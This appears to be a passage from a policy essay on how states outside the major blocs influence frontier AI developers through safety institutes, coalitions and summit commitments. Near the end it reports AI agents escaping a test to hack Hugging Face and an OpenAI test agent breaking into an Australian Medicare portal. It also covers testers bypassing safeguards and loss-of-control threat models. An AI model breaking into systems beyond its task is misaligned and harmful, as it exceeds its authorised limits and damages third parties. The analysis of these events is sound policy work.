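Few countries could match Britain's budget, and other institutes have mostly specialised. Singapore's, based at Nanyang Technological University, has concentrated on how AI behaves in Asian languages and in real products. In 2026 it wrote guidance on testing a whole AI system, such as a bank's chatbot with its databases and filters, rather than the model inside it. This matters to a country that buys models, because its companies can make a fairly safe model dangerous by what they connect it to. Singapore also chairs the AI governance group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The group has issued practical guides on AI that now cover generative systems, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, and this gives Singapore a way to spread its methods to neighbouring countries.

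Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside an existing information technology agency. The institute is known mainly for its published guides to evaluating models and to "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Since Japanese companies tend to treat official guidance as binding, a good guide may change company practice more there than elsewhere.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research laboratory. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis, which the British institute lacks, but the ministry holds the power to order a company to stop something. If the ministry starts to enforce the Act's duties on the most powerful models, it will need people who can judge developers' safety plans.

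Canada's institute, also founded in November 2024, funds much of its research through outside bodies. It has argued that evaluators should disclose their aims and methods as fully as possible while withholding material that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. This standard is useful for judging the British institute, which explained its Mythos tests in detail but works for a government that won't say which models it has seen.

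None of the four has published a pre-release evaluation as prominent as the one of Mythos, but some of their strengths would be expensive for a developer in California to reproduce.

### What the network's joint tests found

The best example is a joint test that Singapore led for the international network of institutes. It used two models with openly available weights, one from Mistral and one from Google, so the institutes needed nobody's permission to test them. Participants including Japan, South Korea, Canada, Kenya and Britain tested the models in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violating privacy, infringing intellectual property, committing violent and non-violent crimes, and getting around safeguards.

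The results, published in June 2025, showed that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also used a language model to grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. An automated test that works in English may therefore make a model look safer than it is in Kiswahili. Kenya's institute is better placed to notice this than one in London.

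A second exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to test their methods for evaluating agents, so the results don't show which agents are safe.

Test methods can determine whether a model is judged dangerous. In its comparison over time, the British institute lets a model use only 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) on each task. In its simulated attacks, it allows up to 100 million, and models were still improving at that limit. One institute could therefore call a model harmless while another, allowing it more computing time, calls it dangerous.

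In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on such choices, on the schedule Kendall had promised. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose and keep results comparable, how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, and what records to keep.

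The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a stated mission to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology.

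Politics probably also influenced the network's change of name. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of the American institute six months earlier, and it was easier for the United States to stay in a network that sounded like a group of measurement laboratories. The new name also describes the network's work more accurately. In June 2026 Chatham House described the United States as a member "on paper". It wanted the network to help governments respond together to a crisis, which the network was not designed to do.

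### Two scientific panels

Technical expertise can also reach other governments through summaries of published research. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, is the most developed example. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the report's content. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. It doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

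The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts wrote it, according to BetaKit. Its chair is Canadian and its secretariat is British, so two states outside the major AI blocs have had a leading part in describing the problem of AI safety to everyone else.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, gets its authority from the General Assembly, which created it in August 2025 in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers AI's dangers, benefits and effects on society, but not its military uses. It must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it,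 and it can also publish shorter thematic briefs. The first brief came out on 21 September 2026, the day Norway and Finland launched their Call.

The UN panel has the better claim to speak for poorer countries, because those countries had a vote on its members. The Safety Report can cover the risks of frontier models in more depth, and a small group can finish it without satisfying 193 governments. Neither body tests models, so no company can cut off their access, but both depend on the evidence that developers and evaluators publish. If institutes lose early access to models, both will know less.

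### Who can withdraw access

The main objection to relying on expertise is that testers need someone else's permission. Events in 2026 showed that both a company and the American government could withhold it.

The US government withdrew its June order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

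On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the British institute. According to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch, although comparable American bodies had received it. Anthropic gave no public reason. The institute had recently published an unflattering report on agents that acted outside their tests, but there is no evidence that this influenced the decision. The institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, which suggests a general restriction on foreign access more than a dispute with Britain.

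OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a British government statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But later that month, reports emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The explanation quoted by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "because they're American companies".

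Less than three weeks later, on 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited talks with Washington and the developers, some at the UN and some at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

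Supporters can reasonably reply that a useful tester is hard to exclude. Britain got its access back quickly, which might not have happened if the institute's work had been worthless to the companies or to Washington. Developers also have a good reason to keep cooperating if they want to avoid a law on AI safety. A parliamentary committee called for one in November, and its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of a statutory power of access among the gaps to fill.

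But the October result is weaker evidence for this reply than it looks. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported American request was about OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all the other models. Britain is also a close American ally whose prime minister and king could both press for access. An equally skilled institute in Switzerland or Kenya might have waited much longer, and no comparable case shows whether skill alone would have been enough.

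The British institute's value to Washington could also fall as American testers improve. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release. If those agencies test well, a British test would provide a second opinion, which is useful but easier to postpone.

Dependence on developers might affect what an institute is willing to publish. The Mythos results are evidence against this, because they were alarming and the institute published them in detail. But Anthropic was itself advertising Mythos's power. It would be harder to publish a finding, just before a profitable launch, that a company's safeguards had failed. The government's ties to the developers are also growing. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide a new British biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in model credits and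 access, and ministers may not want to offend them.

The committee's remedy is to separate the jobs, with the institute providing evidence, ministers deciding which risks are acceptable, and a new regulator able to require independent checks and to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator's powers would deal with a company that refuses to cooperate but wants to sell in Britain. They wouldn't overcome an American order forbidding the company to share the model, because the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

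An institute can do part of its work on open-weight models, which nobody can withhold, as the network did in its joint test of languages. The most capable models are usually closed, so these tests lag behind the frontier, though Kendall said in April that open models were following it rapidly. Testing open models also gives a government trained staff and working methods that it can use if a developer in California offers it a newer model.

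## The case for joint bargaining power, and the case for national interests first

When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, Britain could only negotiate, because it had no means of making the companies refuse. Two groups of writers think every state outside the blocs has this problem. Such a state can pass laws, host summits and train testers and still have nothing that a developer or a great power would fear losing. One group wants these states to join forces to gain that leverage. The other thinks they should stop trying to constrain foreign developers and prepare their own countries for what those companies build, as Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*.

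### Market access on shared terms

According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued in an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-deployment testing. These governments could also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common incident reporting systems. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to develop a joint agenda, with red lines for frontier development, as the June 2027 Geneva summit approaches.

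EU law already requires much of this, so the proposal would mainly add enforcement by large countries outside the EU. Their support may be hard to get. LaForge and Orr say that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, apparently the one that Norway and Finland launched with 22 signatures. But of the five non-EU countries they name, only South Africa signed at the launch, and the statement was not binding. They also cite climate policy as a precedent for collective action, but the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

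### Ten markets and one developer

A country that provides 2% of a developer's revenue can't impose a rule that costs the developer 5% of its revenue, because leaving the country is cheaper. If ten such countries adopt the rule together, the developer's choice between complying and leaving depends on how many of them stick to it.

| Countries in the coalition | Revenue lost by leaving them | Cost of the rule | Cheaper choice |
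|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 billion | $500 million | Comply |
| 3 | $600 million | $500 million | Comply |
| 2 | $400 million | $500 million | Leave |

The coalition could lose seven of its ten members and still get its way. It fails once fewer than three remain.

The coalition is less sturdy than it looks, because if the developer changes its model everywhere, people in a country that has left benefit as much as people in one that stayed. A government could therefore leave, avoid a quarrel with Washington and still get the safer model, as long as most other members stayed.

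The developer might also make a separate version for the members. One version could serve all ten, so tailoring might not cost much more than it would for a single country. At $300 million, a separate version would be cheaper than changing the model everywhere, and the developer would sell the unmodified model to the rest of the world. The members would get some protection against harms from ordinary use, but none against a model that escaped during testing in California.

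A developer acting alone couldn't pay much to break up the coalition, because it would save only $500 million, or $50 million per country, even if it persuaded all ten members to drop the rule. But it could offer early access to a new model, which costs it very little and could be worth far more than $50 million to a government that wants to fix flaws in its banks and hospitals before criminals find them.

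Washington could offer more. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American export programme that includes new financing and a scheme to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. It also describes separate agreements with India and Japan, both on LaForge and Orr's list. These offers could split a safety coalition, although the United States didn't design them for that purpose.

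The United States could also punish members. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht said that it might respond to a challenge to its AI lead by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods or reducing intelligence cooperation, including over Ukraine. He was discussing a joint project to build a frontier model, but the same threats would work against a coalition of regulators. These losses are not part of the developer's calculation. They would fall on a member's exporters and armed forces, whose complaints would probably reach the cabinet before those of its safety institute.

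Members would also suffer if the developer did leave. Suppose customers in each country pay $200 million a year for a model that gives them $1 billion of value. If the developer withdrew the model, it would lose $200 million in annual revenue from each country, and each country would lose $800 million in annual net benefit. *How can the middle powers avoid getting …*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that the producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the gains. Forethought finds this encouraging because other countries could become rich by using AI. In a stand-off, however, it means that the customers have more to lose than the seller.

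Competition among developers would help the coalition's members. If a rival developer accepted the rule and offered a model worth $900 million to the same customers at the same price, each country would lose only $100 million if the first developer left. The coalition is therefore strongest when at least one good developer is willing to comply, and weakest when Washington forbids all American developers to comply.

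The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government can make the decision instead of the company. We can't learn much from it about the harm a longer dispute would do, because the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced.

### Chips, and the threat to turn elsewhere

Some countries could threaten American AI companies' supplies as well as their sales. A data centre for frontier AI needs memory chips, many of them from South Korea, and processors made with Dutch machines. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, explains how a coalition building its own frontier model could use these as a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the sale of AI chips to the project, the members would restrict the machines, raw materials and memory that American AI also needs. Nvidia, the American company that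 designs most of the leading AI chips, would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington to let the sales continue.

He thinks this might work because the members would ask for so little. The United States would only have to keep selling chips to a project it probably didn't take seriously. But he calls it a highly risky bet that would use up the members' best bargaining assets.

Forethought would use the same assets to demand access to frontier models on the terms that American companies get. It argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, but will take them seriously only if they have an alternative, which means being willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Forethought admits that this idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider. It also suggests gentler methods, such as building secure data centres for American developers in return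 for guaranteed access, or adopting their models so widely that cutting a country off would hurt the developer.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* describes a milder threat. India, France and Japan could pool their talent, electricity and hardware skills, and switch to open-weight models if the United States restricted its own. This threat is more credible than a turn to China, but a developer would worry only if the open models were good enough for most of its customers.

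All three plans use the leverage first to get chips, models or better commercial terms. Only Forethought's then adds demands for anything like safety. If the United States seemed on track for total dominance, Forethought would have middle powers demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. Since Washington might refuse, they would also demand that American developers design any superintelligence to refuse to crush them. A government that also wanted independent audits would have to add that demand itself, and its industry would probably want it to settle for access.

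Who owns the assets also matters. The Dutch machines are subject to decisions in the Netherlands and the EU. South Korea and Japan have much of the rest, and both depend on American troops for their defence. Leicht wrote in January that using a position in the chip supply chain to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal", though a sufficiently frightened country might do it anyway. A serious threat would also encourage the United States to build replacements, so the same country might be unable to repeat the threat a decade later.

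### Building models together

ECFR wants middle powers to gain bargaining power by developing AI together. In its view, they can secure access to frontier models either by depending on a superpower or by building their own. It distrusts dependence because the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

ECFR's proposed club would fund joint research into cheaper routes to advanced AI, including AI for robots. Members would also share computing power. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on facilities for up to 100,000 advanced chips, and ECFR would open these to other members in return for money and access to their computers. The club would offer its models to poorer countries, which now often have to choose between American and Chinese systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from an Oxford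 research group, likewise argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome America's lead in computing power, talent and data through separate national efforts.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimates that reaching the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million top-end chips and the data centres to house them. Several European facilities with 100,000 chips each would still leave the club far short of that number. Leicht also budgets $65 billion for staff, including researchers hired away from American companies, and about $80 billion to maintain voters' support, which he describes as effectively "a package of bribes". He told Reed that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion.

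He admits that his figures could be far off. They still cast doubt on ECFR's hope that a new technical approach will make the frontier affordable, because a developer with far more computing power would probably find that approach first. He doesn't expect governments to pay for the project either. The Substack author guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

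Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests a more modest aim, in which middle powers would cooperate enough to keep a choice of suppliers and some bargaining power, without confronting either superpower. They would concentrate on industrial and physical AI, where American platforms are less entrenched, although China is already strong in robotics.

Joint development might not make AI safer. A successful frontier project would add another competitor to the race, and Leicht observes that many safety advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres for this reason. The club might gain enough influence to insist on safety rules, but by then its governments would own a developer that those rules would slow down.

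### A plan to prevent superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Their case starts from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, so its lead can only grow. In this scenario, the race ends with that country dominating all the others, a war to stop it from doing so, or humanity losing control of the AI.

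An ally of the leading country isn't safe in any of these cases. It needs its patron to win the race, keep control of the AI and avoid a devastating war. Even then, it would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. Conjecture and ControlAI call the strategy of allying with the leader "Vassal's Wager". They concede that the future is much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research.

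*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that could start without either superpower and is meant to push countries into a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. For that system, the paper points to existing drafts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to manage the dangers.

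Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. The agreement would also set red lines for research and attach a penalty to each. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence. Members would all act at the same time, so that a superpower's retaliation would be spread across them instead of falling on one.

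The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This sensibly addresses the problem of going first, because a government could sign early without antagonising anyone until enough others had joined. Once the agreement took effect, Conjecture and ControlAI expect trade restrictions to make staying out steadily more expensive. Eventually each superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation.

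The population condition is hard to meet. Together, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily satisfy the GDP condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. In practice the agreement needs India, or several other populous countries whose governments have so far shown more interest in getting AI than in stopping it.

The plan also has to work early because, by its own account, even total economic isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. Enforcement could also get harder. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* argues that inspectors could monitor work on superintelligence today because it needs a huge industrial operation, but that better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years.

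Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" because it describes what stopping the superpowers would take. He also thinks it would be impossible to persuade governments to join, because members would have to commit everything, with no way to back out gradually, and any one of them could gain a great deal by defecting.

### Leicht's case against governing from the periphery

His objection also applies to milder plans. He argues that using a consumer market to regulate foreign companies works best the first time, when mid-level officials negotiate the details and few politicians are watching. The EU managed this with its data protection law. Now presidents pay attention to AI, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. If part of the EU's code became a serious burden, he expects the developer to enlist the US administration to get around it.

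He is also unsure how much the code's transparency requirements add to those in California's law. He thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that most of the people who matter in AI have never heard of the red lines campaigners proposed there.

Leicht goes further and says that such efforts do harm. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety as a European import. When campaigners announce that they want to use foreign laws to restrain American companies, they make the US government more hostile to any treaty that would restrain those companies. They also lose influence in their own countries, because they're asking a government with little leverage to use it for the benefit of the whole world.

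Leicht wants these states to work on three problems at home. First, criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich countries that are less prepared than the United States. A government that can't regulate the models can still fund better defences, and Leicht wants protective technology to advance faster than the AI capabilities that threaten people. Second, he worries that workers may lose their income to AI companies abroad, which their own government could not tax as the American government can. Third, he thinks countries that fear falling behind may start wars or try to shut down the chip supply, which would make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.

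### Winning at deployment

Leicht and Ball (2026) develop the economic side of this argument in *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation. (Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI.) Leicht and Ball say the race middle powers can still win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The paper's summary covers how a country can guarantee its access to imported models, reform its public services to use them, hold a part of the economy that AI companies need, and support citizens when income moves abroad, but it doesn't include testing models.

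*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, written by three guest contributors to the London defence think tank RUSI, proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada. The partnership would fund military AI, run joint war games, and make it easier for specialists to move between the two countries. The partners would also buy AI together, share standards and test systems jointly, with Canada drawing on the British institute's experience. The contributors expect this joint testing to address long-term existential risk as well as immediate security threats. They think people will accept AI at scale only if it is safe.

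RUSI's version is therefore partly a coalition, though a small one. Joint purchasing is meant to increase bargaining power, and common certification to create a market closer in size to those of the great powers. Leicht would rather tie each country into an American-led supply chain. He told Reed that the United States should build the models while its allies supply other things it needs, such as factories, data centres and places to test and produce new medicines.

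They also disagree about how good a country's AI has to be. The RUSI contributors think near-frontier models are enough for nearly all uses outside certain military ones. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if the United States ever withholds its best models because they have become strategically decisive, second-best ones will not protect anybody. A country can risk annoying its supplier if a cut-off would only be a nuisance, as the RUSI contributors' view implies, but it has to be much more careful if frontier access is as important as Leicht fears.

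### How each side answers the other

Supporters of a coalition can reply that the failures Leicht cites were a law from one bloc and statements without penalties. No group of large economies has yet tried setting a shared condition on market access. Leicht also wrote in January 2026, before the heads of several AI companies began calling for slower development. Developers who want their rivals to slow down as well might welcome a rule that applies to all of them, though they would probably prefer it to come from Washington.

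The best reply from the coalition's supporters is that resilience depends on leverage. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht says that middle powers need access to the best foreign defensive tools to be safe from AI-powered threats. A government that relies on those tools needs some way to stop the supplier from withdrawing them. Leicht accepts this, which is why he wants countries to control bottlenecks between AI progress and its real-world effects. He wants to use that power to secure access and income, while the coalition's supporters want to use some of it to secure safety tests.

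Leicht also writes that if middle powers become strong by pursuing their own interests, they might one day affect how others develop AI. That could take too long if Conjecture and ControlAI are right about how quickly the leader's advantage will become permanent. But an early attempt won't help either if the countries making it are too weak to carry it through.

In a reply to Leicht, Anthonio Oladimeji uses Nigeria as an example to argue that countries don't have to choose between national and global aims. He says Nigerian officials who understand the risks of misuse and failed oversight can protect Nigerians better and also contribute more to international negotiations. I think he is right about expertise, which a country can use for both purposes. His argument applies less to bargaining power, because a government that trades its position in the chip supply chain for early access to a model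 can't trade it again for an audit.

### Would the members defect?

Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project to build a rival frontier model, because they need American security guarantees. He can imagine Washington offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. Britain's public statements are consistent with his doubts. In April, Kendall announced work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but said it should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, Reuters reported.

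This doesn't prove that the same governments would abandon a simpler rule on testing, which would cost them much less than their share of $500 billion. Relations with Washington also change. Leicht mentions that Canada's relationship deteriorated quickly, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House.

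A coalition can make it harder for members to leave. For the joint project, Leicht suggests that members contribute most of their money and infrastructure at the start, on terms that don't let a defector take them back. Members of a market coalition could write the condition into law, so that a minister who accepted an American offer would need parliament to repeal the law. That would slow a defection but not prevent it. We lack a case in which several countries passed the same condition and one of them then turned down a valuable exemption.

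### Would the United States retaliate?

The United States showed with its June order that it can cut other countries off from frontier models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to these models. Leicht thinks Washington was dealing with a domestic cybersecurity worry and barely thought about its allies. The order wasn't a response to anything foreign governments had done, so it doesn't show whether the United States would cut countries off to punish a safety rule.

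The American reaction would depend largely on the rule, and the demands most likely to change a developer's behaviour are also the most likely to make Washington respond. President Trump's executive order already asks developers for tests before release. If a coalition required similar tests and accepted the American results, companies would have little extra work and Washington would have less to resent. It would probably object more to audits that gave foreign officials access to unreleased models. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would almost certainly provoke retaliation, because its penalties target research that American companies consider their main business.

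### Is resilience enough if a model escapes?

Better defences at home are clearly useful against criminals who use AI. They may also help against escaped systems roughly like those of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, because well-defended networks are harder for such agents to enter. A country can improve its own defences without anyone's permission. There is still a case for joint work, since Chatham House concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

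Conjecture and ControlAI worry about a different risk, an AI so capable that losing control of it would be irreversible. No country could protect itself from that by strengthening its hospitals and power grid, and Leicht doesn't claim that it could. He argues that middle powers can't prevent such a system from being built, so they should focus their effort where it makes a difference.

If Leicht is right that these states lack influence, his advice to put national interests first holds even when the danger is extreme. If a coalition has some chance of working, a more severe danger strengthens the case for trying, because even a small reduction in the risk of an irreversible disaster could be worth more than a large improvement in national defences. That argument fails if the attempt increases the risk. Leicht thinks it might, by convincing Americans that AI safety is a foreign scheme to regulate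 their economy without their consent.

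## Which approach has changed what developers and great powers do

Leicht's advice depends on the factual claim that states outside the blocs can do little to change how frontier developers behave. We can test this claim by looking for a change in what a developer or a great power did, dating the change, and asking whether it would have happened anyway. Only rules, convening and expertise have a record to test, because joint bargaining is still untried and a government that puts national interests first isn't trying to change developers' conduct.

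### The promises companies made in Seoul

The best candidate for a case where convening changed what developers do is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

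By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, but none of the Chinese ones had. The Seoul summit had little influence on three of the twelve, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. The other nine published after it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all did so in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline. Companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to publish so close together, so the summit probably caused some of them to publish, or at least to publish sooner.

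The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although setting a stopping point was their most important promise in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded companies' safety practices more broadly in December 2025 and gave none higher than a C+.

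Companies have also weakened their promises with few consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The commitments contain no penalty, and no signatory was responsible for objecting. Google got some bad publicity that year when sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and the matter ended there.

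Law now gives the promises some force, though not the law of any state that hosted a summit. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they don't. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to something similar. The Seoul summit seems to have helped make such documents normal, which made it easier for legislators elsewhere to require them.

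### The search for a model changed by a law

There is almost no evidence that binding rules have had an effect. No publicly documented case shows a developer changing, delaying or withdrawing a frontier model because of an AI safety law in a non-bloc state. There is also no public record of a fine or corrective order against a frontier developer under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the most likely place to find one.

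This is weak evidence that such laws can't work, because the approach has barely been tried. South Korea's grace period still applies, and the other countries with ambitious bills haven't passed them. But supporters can't yet point to a success.

Data protection law has done more to change what developers do. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, which returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, then agreed to a plan that gave users more notice and an easier way to object. Both regulators used existing laws, and both companies responded within weeks. However, the changes were local and concerned privacy, and they didn't make either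 company's models less dangerous to people elsewhere.

Some statistical evidence also suggests that developers treat markets differently. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so the friction would have to come from other laws, such as privacy or online safety laws, and some companies may just launch at home first. If Britain and the EU were otherwise alike, the EU's additional rules would account for the difference of about four percentage points. Even then, a delayed release gives Europeans the same model a few weeks later, which isn't what advocates of safety laws hope to achieve.

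### Fixes that developers credit to testers

The evidence for expertise is more direct, because developers have described specific changes. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had responded by restructuring them instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI reported the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes.

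Anthropic and OpenAI might have fixed these faults anyway, because their own testers or others they hire might have found them later. But both companies say what was found, who found it and what they repaired, and no one can do that for the other two approaches. A repaired safeguard usually protects people in every country where the company sells the model, including countries that have no institute of their own.

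These are the companies' own accounts, and both had reasons to look cooperative. Anthropic also credited the American and British testers together, so Britain's share isn't clear. Narayan, the British AI minister, made a broader claim in December 2025, when Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported him as saying that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". The institute found that, over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. That fits the minister's claim, but developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, and the institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

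No developer has publicly credited a state institute outside the United States with persuading it to delay or withhold a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 although British testers had found ways around some of its safeguards. The British institute therefore has a documented influence on how developers repair their models, but that influence doesn't seem to extend to whether they release them.

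### The great powers

The United States and China have signed several summit declarations, but it is hard to find a policy that either country changed as a result. The United States announced its AI safety institute at the time of Britain's Bletchley summit, but it would probably have built something similar anyway. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, including testing, two days before the summit opened.

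The clearest candidate is from October 2026, when the British institute resumed testing frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing by bodies outside the United States. If British diplomacy brought about the resumption, as Narayan suggested, a state outside the major blocs got a great power to reverse a decision within weeks, though Britain only regained access it had before. No comparable case is known for China.

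### The breach of an Australian health portal

The incidents of June to October 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because all three approaches faced the same problem at the same time. The best documented incident began on 19 June, Australian time. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public.

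OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal didn't hold individual records and the agent viewed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the hack as minor, but he was much angrier about how long his government had to wait to hear of it.

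The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a request from a senator. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
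| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

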